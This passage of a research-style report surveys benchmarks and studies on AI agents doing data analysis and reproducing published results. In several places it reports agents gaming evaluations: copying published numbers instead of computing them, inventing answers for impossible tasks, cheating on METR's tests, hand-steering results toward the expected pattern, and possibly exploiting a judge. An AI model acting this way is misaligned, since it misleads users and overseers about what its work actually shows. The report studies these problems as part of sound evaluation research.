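Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the tasks it had trained on and 60% of the test tasks. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions did not close the gap. Claude revised them over 24 rounds using the judge's feedback, and the final version worked about as well as the original.

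One task was to train a small neural network to produce a regular signal. When the training failed, Faraday's coding agent tried to set the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the expected pattern and then picked a version that happened to show it. A checker that compared only the figures could have rewarded this approach. The researchers chose such examples from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest, so they don't represent its typical work.

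The judge that scored the final test had also supplied the training rewards, so part of Faraday's lead may come from learning to produce work that this judge scores highly. In a blind comparison, experts with a PhD or studying for one preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases. But the researchers had picked cases in which the judge had already scored Faraday well ahead.

They also measured how closely the judge's rankings matched the experts', on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. The average was 0.19, compared with 0.30 between two experts. These tasks were probably harder to rank than most, because the judge had disagreed with a simpler judge on them. Two runs of the judge matched each other much better, at 0.66. Averaging three runs, as the researchers did later in training, therefore reduces random noise but can't remove a bias that all three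 share.

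## Benchmark evidence: analysis tasks with known answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. In most benchmarks for data analysis, the designers settle the correct answers before any agent starts, whereas Faraday's final test relied on a judge's opinion. A typical task has one or more data files, a question, a sandbox where the agent can run code, and a reference answer. When the agent finishes, a program compares its answer with the reference. If the task calls for a chart or a written explanation, a person or another model may grade the result against a rubric.

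### From code snippets to whole analyses

*Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 benchmarks. The earliest is DS-1000, from November 2022. Its 1,000 problems come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The model completes a short piece of code, and software runs the code on test cases. The model doesn't have to find a file or choose an analysis.

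Later benchmarks contain whole tasks. DSBench has 466 data-analysis questions from real competitions. ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks from 44 peer-reviewed papers, and nine experts checked them. BixBench covers the analysis of biological data, and Stanford HAI (2026) cites it among the evidence that the best agents score about half as well as PhD experts on complete research tasks.

The best early scores were 34.1% on DSBench and 32.4% on ScienceAgentBench, where models had three attempts per task. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) still quotes both figures, but they come from 2024 models and are now mainly of historical interest.

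On Princeton University's leaderboard for ScienceAgentBench, the best score is 33.3%, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). With a different scaffold, o3 scored only 9.8%. GPT-5 scored 30.4%. The leaderboard has no models from 2026. The Princeton team has paused adding models while it studies how reliable agents are, according to a note on its *SciCode Leaderboard*.

Current agents are probably much better than these scores suggest. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* has 70 tasks based on researchers' own work. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, completed 68.1% of them, compared with 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 40% for Claude Fable 5.1. These tasks differ from the ones behind the earlier scores, so the gap between 33% and 68% doesn't measure progress.

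### Four benchmarks from 2026

Four newer benchmarks each focus on a different difficulty. *LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about 17 US government surveys whose documentation averages about 263,000 tokens. *CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) places the necessary files among hundreds of others, with an average of 980 files per task. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines 102 tasks from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group with 242 built on public data. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents find patterns planted in public tables.

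| Benchmark | Tasks | Date | Setups tested | Lowest result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongDA | 505 | January 2026 | 11 | 12.2% (gpt-oss-120b) | 69.2% (GPT-5) |
| CoDA-Bench | 1,009 | June 2026 | 10 | 43.8% (OpenHands with Kimi K2.6) | 61.1% (Mini-SWE-Agent with GPT-5.5) |
| AgenticDataBench | 344 | July 2026 | 12 | 31.6% (Codex with Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 48.8% (Codex with Kimi K2.5) |
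| SleuthBench | 140 | September 2026 | 6 | 50.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) | 80.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

AgenticDataBench gives partial credit, so 48.8% is an average score, not the share of tasks solved. All four tests predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

In LongDA, agents struggled most with finding information. To calculate how many adults have a certain condition, for example, an agent has to find the right variable, the definition of the population and the survey weights, which make the sample represent the whole country. GPT-5 scored 69.2%, and having it reason for longer didn't help (68.9%). When Li and colleagues removed the tool for searching the documentation, its score dropped to 58.3%. GPT-5 also lost some points for reasons unrelated to statistics, since it answered only 91.1% of the questions in the required format.

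CoDA-Bench separates finding the data from analysing it. The best agent used exactly the right files in 83.0% of tasks but gave the right answer in only 61.1%. On a harder set of 119 tasks, another agent, running GPT-5.5, scored 44.5% when it had to find the files itself and 68.9% when it was told where they were. Zhang and colleagues read 200 failed runs. For GPT-5.5, 44.0% of failures came from wrong analysis code and 33.0% from wrong files. Crashes, timeouts and missing software caused only 6.5%, so most failures would have given the agent no error message to act on.

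AgenticDataBench shows how much a model's score depends on its scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.6% in Claude Code but 31.6% in Codex, where it often stopped early. The highest-scoring pairing, Codex with Kimi K2.5, completed only 59.5% of its steps successfully, compared with at least 88% for every other pairing, but it tried many approaches and recovered from its errors.

Sun and colleagues traced the largest share of failures to the analysis itself, including checking data, summarising it and calculating statistics. Some agents also ran out of time because they reloaded files of about 1 GB at every step. An agent that kept its tables in memory did best on those tasks. But scores barely improved when the researchers reran failed tasks with higher limits, so time limits were not the main problem.

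### One task from prompt to grade

SleuthBench has two kinds of questions. The six models correctly answered 83.8% of those about faults in the data, but only 41.9% of those about how the columns affect an outcome. Jia and colleagues describe one question of the second kind in detail.

The researchers started with a public table of traffic on an American highway, cut to 1,000 rows. Their software raised the traffic volume in rows where exactly one of two columns, `month` and `temp`, was above its median, and lowered it in the others. Neither column alone reveals this pattern, because among rows with above-median temperatures, for example, the increases and decreases roughly cancel out. A second program checked that the planted pattern was clear enough in the edited table. The reference answer was therefore `month, temp`.

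The agent received the table, already loaded into Python, and a question in everyday business language. It had to name the two columns that look fairly ordinary separately but together reveal the strongest unusual pattern in traffic. It was instructed to return only the answer and to use only the table and its tools.

The model in this case, GPT-5.6 Luna, compared pairs of columns in several ways, including by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the values of a pair reduces uncertainty about the traffic. Its answer, `weather_description, month`, was graded "incorrect". A small model, GPT-4o mini, grades answers that software can't check directly. It can mark an incomplete answer as partly correct, but the reported accuracy counts only fully correct answers.

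Luna's choice probably resulted from sparse data. The table has 28 weather descriptions and 12 months, which make 336 possible combinations, or about three rows for each. With so few rows per combination, a pair can look informative by chance.

In a second attempt, Luna also had access to precomputed statistics and fitted models. It compared six fitted interaction effects, which show how one column's effect depends on another, and chose the correct pair. Across all six language models, access to the precomputed results raised accuracy on such questions from 41.9% to 68.0%, while accuracy on data faults stayed about the same. The language models could often interpret suitable evidence but had trouble choosing an analysis that would produce it.

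### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The agent is often several times faster than the expert.

METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t*, the predicted chance of success is

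P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate *p* as

*h*(1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>.

If *h* is 40 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 10 hours and the 99% horizon is only about 24 minutes. A user who needs a dependable analysis therefore can't rely on the 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks.

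*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) is METR's latest update. According to a news report on it, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the time horizon for models such as GPT-6 Astra is about one working week. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold per year.

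The estimate is imprecise at this length. Before the update, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test were designed to take 16 hours or more, The Decoder reported. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The update added longer tasks, but people's times for those are also estimates.

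Cheating adds further uncertainty. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts that broke the rules. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

Equal multiples of time don't represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

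METR's tasks also differ from much of data analysis. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success criteria that software can check. METR reports that agents do worse when tasks are messier and when graders judge the work as a whole. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

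A short data analysis task can still be hard to get right. The second clinic's question would take a human analyst only a few minutes, but the 999s could easily mislead an agent.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real office tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

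### Wrong answer keys and generous margins

A benchmark score can be wrong because the reference answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues took their answers from notebooks on Kaggle and reran the code to confirm each number. This shows that the notebook produces the number, but not that its author analysed the data correctly. If the author had averaged a column that still contained 999s for missing values, the rerun would confirm the bad average, and an agent that removed the 999s would fail the task.

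Questions can also be badly worded. The researchers drafted 1,395 questions and had a panel of models attempt them. When the panel did badly on a question, another model checked it for ambiguous wording, missing information or more than one possible answer. This stage eliminated 242 questions and human reviewers removed another 144, in all more than a quarter of the drafts. Some were probably too flawed to repair, and a benchmark with less screening would count correct answers to such questions as failures.

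The same process made questions harder if the panel solved them too often. The 61.1% score therefore comes from deliberately difficult questions, and an agent might do better on an analyst's ordinary work.

Graders can also be too generous. LongDA accepts a number if it is within 5% of the reference or within 1, whichever margin is larger. If the true share of people with a disease is 40%, an answer between 38% and 42% passes. If it is 4%, anything from 3% to 5% passes, so the answer can be off by a quarter. Li and colleagues say the minimum margin keeps the test from being too strict on small numbers. They also tried other percentages and found that the ranking of the models stayed much the same. That supports comparisons between models, but the share of answers accepted still depends on the margin.

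A small error in a result can hide a serious mistake in the method. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an agent that calculated the water balance of large river basins without accounting for how much of each map square was land. Its numbers were within a few per cent of the correct ones. The graders in that evaluation required exact matches, but the numbers could have passed if the graders had allowed a 5% margin. The same omission might cause a much larger error along a coast.

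### Answers the model may have seen

A benchmark is contaminated if its answers were in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer without doing the analysis. Jia and colleagues cite earlier research in which models memorised popular tables and did better on datasets they had seen in training. CoDA-Bench could be contaminated because its answers come from public notebooks, although the researchers rewrote many of the questions.

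SleuthBench uses planted patterns to address this problem. Remembering the original traffic table doesn't reveal which two columns the researchers used. The researchers can also generate new versions of the questions if the old ones end up in training data. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that familiar column names may still help a model guess.

The answers in LongDA come from official reports that the agent can't open during the test. But the reports are public, so a model might have read them in training. GPT-5 often seemed to guess the names of survey variables before consulting the documentation, which Li and colleagues attribute to its knowledge of survey conventions. That knowledge is useful to an analyst, but a final score doesn't show whether a model used it to work out an answer or remembered the answer from training.

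AgenticDataBench includes 102 tasks built on anonymised business data from Ant Group, which models are less likely to have seen than public data, but these tasks are not clearly harder than the public ones. The best agent scored 74.0% on Ant Group's loan-risk tasks and 23.3% on tasks using public real-estate data, so the type of analysis seems to matter more than whether the data is private.

### Tidy questions with one right answer

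Benchmark questions often contain information that an analyst would have to discover. One SleuthBench question includes the fact that a category label stands for missing values, and the agent has to identify which one. The clinic's manager gave no such hint about the 999s. An agent can find a fault more easily when it has been told one exists than when it has to decide to check on its own, so the 83.8% accuracy on data faults may overstate how well agents find them in everyday use.

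Vague questions cause the opposite problem. SleuthBench's business versions include a question about which columns "behave unexpectedly when considered together". Jia and colleagues use this wording for three different planted patterns and accept only one pair of columns as correct each time. A real table may contain other surprising pairs, and analysts can rank them by different criteria. They reply that their software checks whether the planted pattern stands out from its competitors, but the check relies on their own definition of standing out.

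Li and colleagues reduced ambiguity by adding definitions from the official reports to some questions. Zhang and colleagues had people remove questions that readers could interpret in several ways. Both measures make the grading fairer, but they also leave the agent fewer decisions to make. For the first clinic's question, a benchmark would have to either specify what to do with the zeros or mark a defensible answer wrong.

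SciAgentArena's *A Living Benchmark for AI Agents in Science*, which has about 200 tasks, finds agents useful for analyses with clear structure and criteria but uneven on open-ended research questions.

Checking only the final number also leaves much of the analysis untested. Li and colleagues point out that LongDA does not assess the quality of the code or the explanation, and does not require a standard error or confidence interval. An agent could estimate every average correctly and still be unable to judge whether a one-minute difference is larger than chance would produce. A shortcut such as dropping every wait over two hours would pass if it gave the right number.

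### One success or success every time

The number of attempts can change a score greatly. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 0.875), but all three times only 12.5% of the time. The 87.5% figure is useful if someone can recognise the correct answer among the three, but the clinic's manager usually can't, having asked the question because the answer was unknown.

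Scale Labs therefore averages three runs, rather than counting the best one, in its test of 82 biomedical research tasks. It reports separately that at least one of its 12 setups solved each of 64 tasks, or 78%. That is the share a user would get right by trying all 12 setups and picking out a correct result whenever there was one, not the success rate of any one agent.

An agent's repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent with GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. Rerunning an analysis and comparing the results can reveal problems when the agent succeeds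 only some of the time, but if it always makes the same mistake, the runs may agree on a wrong answer.

Łabędzki and colleagues used a simulated supply chain to measure accuracy and consistency. An agent had to work out which products from which suppliers had caused poor quality and lost sales. The researchers tested 15 setups, each five times under four conditions. They scored each run by dividing the number of correctly identified supplier-product pairs by the number of pairs in the agent's answer, the reference answer or both.

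They then lowered each average score *m* according to how much the results varied:

utility = *m* × e<sup>−2.25 CV<sup>0.88</sup></sup>,

where CV is the standard deviation divided by the average. Suppose one agent scores 0.8 in all five runs, while another gets four perfect scores and one zero. Both average 0.8. The first keeps a utility of 0.8, but the second has a CV of 0.5 and its utility falls to about 0.24.

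GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort did best, with an average score of 0.87 and a utility of 0.70. The researchers considered most other setups too inconsistent to work unsupervised, even when their average scores looked acceptable. The size of the penalty for inconsistency is a judgement about how much it costs a business, so the utility of 0.70 is not a probability of success. A company that checks every result might accept a less consistent agent if the checks cost less than doing the analysis.

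## Reproduction evidence: recomputing published results

Published studies are another source of known answers. They already report their results, and many include data and code, so researchers can have an agent redo the analysis and compare its results with the published ones. The data also have the oddities of real research.

One way to redo a study is to reproduce it, which means obtaining the published results again from the same data. Suppose the second clinic publishes a report saying that its average wait fell by 4.0 minutes, along with clinic2.csv and its final script. The easiest way to reproduce that result is to rerun the script, which removes the twelve 999s and prints averages of 42.0 and 38.0.

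A re-implementation is a reproduction with newly written code. The analyst has the data and the report's description of the method, which may be only "we compared average waits before and after the change". If the report doesn't mention the 999s, a script that follows this description exactly will show a rise of 15.2 minutes. A replication tests the claim on new data, such as records from a third clinic that switched to the same booking system.

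### Running the authors' own code

CORE-Bench, released in 2024, tests whether an agent can run a paper's code and find particular results in the output. It has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, according to *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026). In the easiest version, the agent already has the output and only needs to interpret it. In the hardest, it has a README file with instructions and must install the software and run everything itself.

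When CORE-Bench came out, the best agent scored about 20% on the hardest version. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 held the record with the benchmark team's own scaffold, at 51%. The newer Opus 4.5 scored only 42% with that scaffold, but 78% when Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025, the team reported that fixing grading errors raised the score to 95%. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now lists the benchmark as solved.

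Some of the grading errors came from how the team set the range of accepted answers. It ran each task three times by hand and based the range on how much the three results varied. If all three were identical, the range had no width, and even a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Some questions also had more than one valid reading. The team regraded eight tasks as correct and dropped a ninth, whose code downloads data from a web address that no longer works. These problems were much harder to notice when agents failed most tasks.

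The effect of changing the scaffold depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 44% in the team's scaffold to 62% in Claude Code, but Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code. The team suspects that the 4.5 models work better with Claude Code because Anthropic tuned them for it.

CORE-Bench is a fairly easy test by today's standards. Its papers come from CodeOcean, a site where researchers deposit their code together with a working software environment, so most of the projects were already in good order. The benchmark also excludes code that took 45 minutes or more to run and covers only some of each paper's results.

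### Social science code in its usual state

Most researchers' code is less tidy. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) built SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark based on 54 papers, many from leading general science journals. They ran the code by hand and kept only results that came out the same in three runs. They removed titles, authors' names and other identifying details but otherwise left the files as they were. Most of the 221 tasks ask for a specific result, such as a coefficient. Ten are impossible because data or code is missing, and the agent should say so.

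Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, averaged over three runs. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

Much of the gap between Claude Code and Codex came from whether they could get the code to start. Scripts pointed to folders that existed only on the author's computer, or needed R packages that weren't installed. Claude Code fixed all of these problems. Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of the tasks, even though the researchers had added instructions to help it build a working script. When it did answer, it was right 75.5% of the time.

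Alizadeh and colleagues excluded papers whose code failed to produce at least two figures or tables from the main text, so these scores don't measure how much of social science is reproducible. Another benchmark, REPRO-Bench, deliberately includes papers that reproduce badly and has the agent rate each one's reproducibility from 1 to 4. The best published accuracy on it was 36.6%, from an older agent, so judging how well a paper reproduces may be harder than running its code.

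### Remembered and copied answers

An agent could also give the right number because it has memorised the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues found little sign of this in their own benchmark. Asked to identify the papers from the anonymised files, Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for 11.1% of papers, and Codex for none. Neither agent's accuracy differed much between papers published before and after its training data ended. Claude Code scored 93.3% on the older papers and 96.2% on the newer ones, while Codex scored 62.9% and 62.5%.

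When Alizadeh and colleagues reran CORE-Bench's social science tasks, both agents scored 100% if they could see the papers' titles and authors. With these details removed, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents had earned part of their original scores by looking up or inferring answers instead of computing them. The share of tasks Codex left unanswered also rose from zero to 16.7%. Hiding titles and authors shouldn't make code harder to run, so Codex may previously have found answers some other way when the code failed. Removing the details could also have broken some of the packages.

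An agent doesn't need to have memorized a result if it can read the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their test twice, first with the paper's PDF included, and then with the PDF and an instruction to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the published ones.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
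|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, paper and instruction to match | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

With the paper available, Claude Code got 11 of its 30 attempts at the impossible tasks wrong. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate one. The instruction to match the published number made Codex much worse on these tasks but had no clear effect on Claude Code. Alizadeh and colleagues describe Claude Code's score as falling from 100% to 70.0% under pressure, but access to the paper alone had already lowered it to 63.3%.

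On the other tasks, the instruction seemed to help Codex. It left 0.5% of tasks unanswered, compared with 12.2% when it had the paper but not the instruction. Codex may have worked harder to fix the code. But the correct answer to these tasks is usually in the paper, so the score doesn't show whether Codex repaired the code or copied the number.

### The same papers with and without code

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, a preregistered study, measures how much the original authors' code helps agents reproduce published results. The study divided 16 papers into 35 tasks. All 16 were published in *Psychological Science* in 2025 and had passed the journal's own reproducibility check. Two agents attempted each task both with and without the code, for a total of 140 runs. The agents always had the data and the manuscript. A target, which is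 a group of numbers reported together, counted as reproduced only if every number in it matched.

| Agent's model | Targets reproduced with code | Targets reproduced without code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 39.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% | 41.3% |

The share of targets the agents reproduced was roughly 30 percentage points higher when they had the code. The choice of model mattered far less. The share also varied between papers, from 30.2% to 86.8% with all runs pooled.

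Even with the code, these scores are well below Claude Code's 93.4% on SocSci-Repro-Bench. One reason is that a single wrong number fails a whole target. With code, GPT-5.5 got 85.5% of individual numbers right and Claude got 83.7%. The rules were also stricter. Before producing a first complete set of results, the agent could change file paths and software settings but not the analysis, and afterwards it could not adjust its methods to get closer to the paper's results.

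The comparison between the two models depends on how the scoring treats rounding. Suppose a paper reports 0.12 and an agent calculates 0.1236, which rounds to 0.12 but differs from it by 3%. Under a stricter rule that made no allowance for rounding, GPT-5.5's score with code fell to 57.4%, while Claude's barely changed. For about 55% of the numbers, the stricter rule required more precision than the paper had reported, so the rule that allows for rounding seems fairer.

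Each agent had one attempt per task and condition, so the study can't show how much its results would vary across attempts. The agents could also see the published numbers in the manuscript. The researchers required a record of the command that produced each result, but acknowledge that this can't completely rule out copying.

### Rebuilding 48 papers from their methods

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) hid both the code and the published results from the agent. They used 48 economics and political science papers that people working with the Institute for Replication had already fully reproduced. A language model described each paper's data and methods without the results. It also copied the 222 results tables, and the researchers' software blanked out the numbers. The agent then wrote a Python script to fill in each table from the original data.

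Software compared the completed tables with the originals cell by cell. The tables contained 14,214 numbers, including 5,149 regression coefficients, which estimate how an outcome changes with another variable. The researchers tested seven setups, each combining a model with a scaffold.

Between 75% and 91% of the reproduced coefficients had the same sign as the published ones, depending on the setup. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The best setup was GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold.

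Kohler and colleagues also checked whether each new coefficient fell within the original 95% confidence interval:

|*b*<sub>new</sub> − *b*<sub>published</sub>| / SE ≤ 1.96,

where SE is the published standard error. Over 80% of the best setup's coefficients passed, and more than half did in every setup.

That is a lenient test for a reproduction. The standard error allows for variation between samples, but the agent uses the original sample, so a faithful script should give the same number. If the published coefficient is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, anything from about 0.11 to 0.89 passes. The strongest setups matched just over 40% of coefficients exactly after rounding.

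The researchers graded each number in a table from A, for a difference under 2%, to E, for a difference of at least 60% or the wrong sign, then averaged these into a grade for the table. Even the best setup on this measure earned an A on only about a quarter of its tables and an A or a B on about 60%. A table still gets an A if half its numbers earn an A and the other half earn a B, even though a B allows a difference of almost 20%.

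Kohler and colleagues' informal inspection suggests that most of the large differences came from mismatched units rather than wrong analyses, such as when a paper reported dollars but its data file used cents. Others came from real mistakes, such as choosing the wrong one of several similar data files.

### Blank cells, scaffolds and reruns

The agents also left many cells blank, and the scores above ignore those cells. These are the shares of cells that each setup filled in with a usable number, whether right or wrong:

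| Scaffold and model | All numbers | Coefficients | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 86% | 84% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 85% | 84% | 80% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 81% | 77% | 73% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5 | 77% | 84% | 64% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 | 76% | 79% | 57% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 66% | 67% | 55% |

OpenCode with GPT-5.4 filled in 86% of the coefficients and got the sign right for 91% of those, or roughly 78% of all the coefficients. When the researchers counted blanks as failures, it was no longer the best setup for whole papers.

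GPT-5.4 had both the highest and the lowest share of correct signs, with 91% in the OpenCode scaffold and 75% in mini-SWE-agent. In OpenCode it made more than twice as many tool calls as the other setups, many of them to read files, which may have helped it resolve unclear points in the data. But the evidence that extra effort itself improves results is weak. Within the same paper and setup, doubling the number of tokens a model wrote was associated with an improvement of only 0.10 on a five-point grading scale, which could be chance.

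To measure consistency, Kohler and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex analyse 20 of the papers three times each. More than 80% of the tables stayed within one grade across the three runs. Individual coefficients were much less stable. In 25% to 32% of comparisons between two runs, the same agent's estimates of the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 times the published standard error. Two runs with the same data and instructions could therefore produce noticeably different numbers.

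### Checks for copied results

In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, agents could see the published results and often copied them. The researchers then hid the results and searched every run for signs of cheating. Software listed every file path and web address an agent had used, and a language model reviewed its actions. The model flagged too many runs, so people inspected the serious cases and reran any in which the agent had broken the rules.

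A language model separately checked whether agents had typed results directly into their scripts instead of calculating them from the data. It found no sign of this in 293 runs and flagged 42. The flagged runs had lower grades on average, so typed-in results don't seem to explain the agents' success.

The agents' models could still have memorized the papers during training. Kohler and colleagues tested this with ten further papers, five from before the models' training cutoff and five from after. They found no significant difference between the two groups, but ten papers are too few to rule one out. Memorization would also have helped less here than with a single-answer question, because the agent had to write working Python code and the original authors had mostly used Stata or R.

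### Details that papers left out

A re-implementation can fail even if the agent follows the paper perfectly, because the paper may leave out a necessary detail. Kohler and colleagues give three examples:

| Missing detail | Choice by Claude Code | Choice by OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which number stands for Democrats in the `party` column | 100 | 200 | 200 |
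| Which codes mean support for Democrats | A1 and A2 | A4 and A5 | A4 and A5 |
| Which F-statistic the table contains | Default in its Python library | Kleibergen–Paap | Kleibergen–Paap |

The party code shows how a small gap can change a result without causing an error message. Suppose a file contains only Democrats and Republicans, and a simple regression estimates

*y* = *a* + *bD*,

where *D* is 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans. If the agent mixes up the codes, it uses *D*′ = 1 − *D* instead, and the equation becomes

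*y* = (*a* + *b*) − *bD*′.

The coefficient has the right size but the wrong sign. The model fits the data exactly as well as before, so the usual measures of fit don't reveal the mistake. If the file also contained the politicians' names, the agent could check the code by looking up a few of them.

The F-statistic example comes from instrumental variables analysis. To estimate the effect of one factor on another, researchers use something that influences the first factor but should affect the outcome only through it. The F-statistic measures how strong that influence is. The Kleibergen–Paap version allows for uneven noise in the data, which the simplest version does not. The paper didn't specify which version it used. Claude Code used its library's default, and its table received a D. OpenCode's agent worked out which version the authors had used and calculated it by hand, and its table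 received a B.

An analyst who had only the paper could have made the same wrong guesses. The original code would have settled all three questions, which helps explain why access to code made such a difference in the *Psychological Science* study. Kohler and colleagues suggest treating code as the authoritative record of what researchers did and using the paper to explain why they did it.

### Agents' errors and papers' omissions

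Agents also made mistakes that a better paper wouldn't have prevented. In one table, Codex with GPT-5.4 swapped the data for the "natural" and "controlled" versions of the experiment, contradicting the description it had received.

To estimate how common each kind of failure was, Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the original authors' code with the agents' scripts and trace the differences. It attributed the largest share to papers that described their code incompletely or incorrectly, and the second largest to the agents' mistakes. It attributed some of the rest to missing data and to faulty summaries of the methods, which another model had written before the agents started.

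The exact shares are uncertain. When people checked 53 of the differences, they agreed that 49 were real and meaningful. But they confirmed the stated cause for only 33 of those, judged it wrong for six and were unsure about ten. In a separate set of 334 differences, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to the agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6% to it.

The causes also overlap. An omission in a paper appears in these counts only if the agent guesses wrong. OpenCode's agent was missing the same party code as Claude Code but guessed it correctly, so the omission caused no difference in its results. A strong agent therefore makes a paper seem more complete than it is.

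Re-implementation is hard for people too. In PaperBench, an earlier test, agents tried to recreate machine-learning research from papers presented at a 2024 conference. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the best agent scored 27% and human experts 41% under comparable conditions. Current agents may well do better.

### Testing one claim from each of 180 studies

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a less specific task. Each agent received a dataset, the full paper and a short claim, such as that one condition increased an outcome more than another. It had to write its own code to test the claim, without seeing the original study's code. Claude Opus 4.7 did this five times for each of 180 studies, and the researchers averaged the results.

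They measured effects using Cohen's *d*, which for two groups is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. At the first clinic, a one-minute rise with a standard deviation of 20 minutes gives *d* = 1/20 = 0.05. They counted an effect as closely matched if its *d* was within 0.05 of the published value.

In 11 studies, none of the five runs produced a usable effect size. In the other 169, the agent reached the same conclusion as the original study 80% of the time but closely matched its effect size only 24% of the time. Half of the agent's estimates were within 0.20 of the original effect size. GPT-5.5 closely matched the effect size in 34% of studies and GLM-5.1 in 31%, and both agreed with the original conclusions about as often as the first agent did.

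Converting different kinds of analysis to one scale also introduced errors. In nine runs, an agent used a rank-based test, obtained a statistic of 15 and mistakenly reported it as a *z*-score. The conversion then gave an effect size of about 40,000. The researchers manually checked every effect size above 10 and excluded these runs, but a similar mistake with a less extreme result could have gone unnoticed.

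For 82 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the agent's results with those of human analysts from an earlier project:

| | Agent | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original study | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |

This doesn't show that the agent was the better analyst, because the people were free to choose their own methods, and results vary more when analysts have no target to match. The agent had instructions to test the claim using the paper, which may have kept it closer to the original analysis. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones, but only at 0.11 with the human analysts'.

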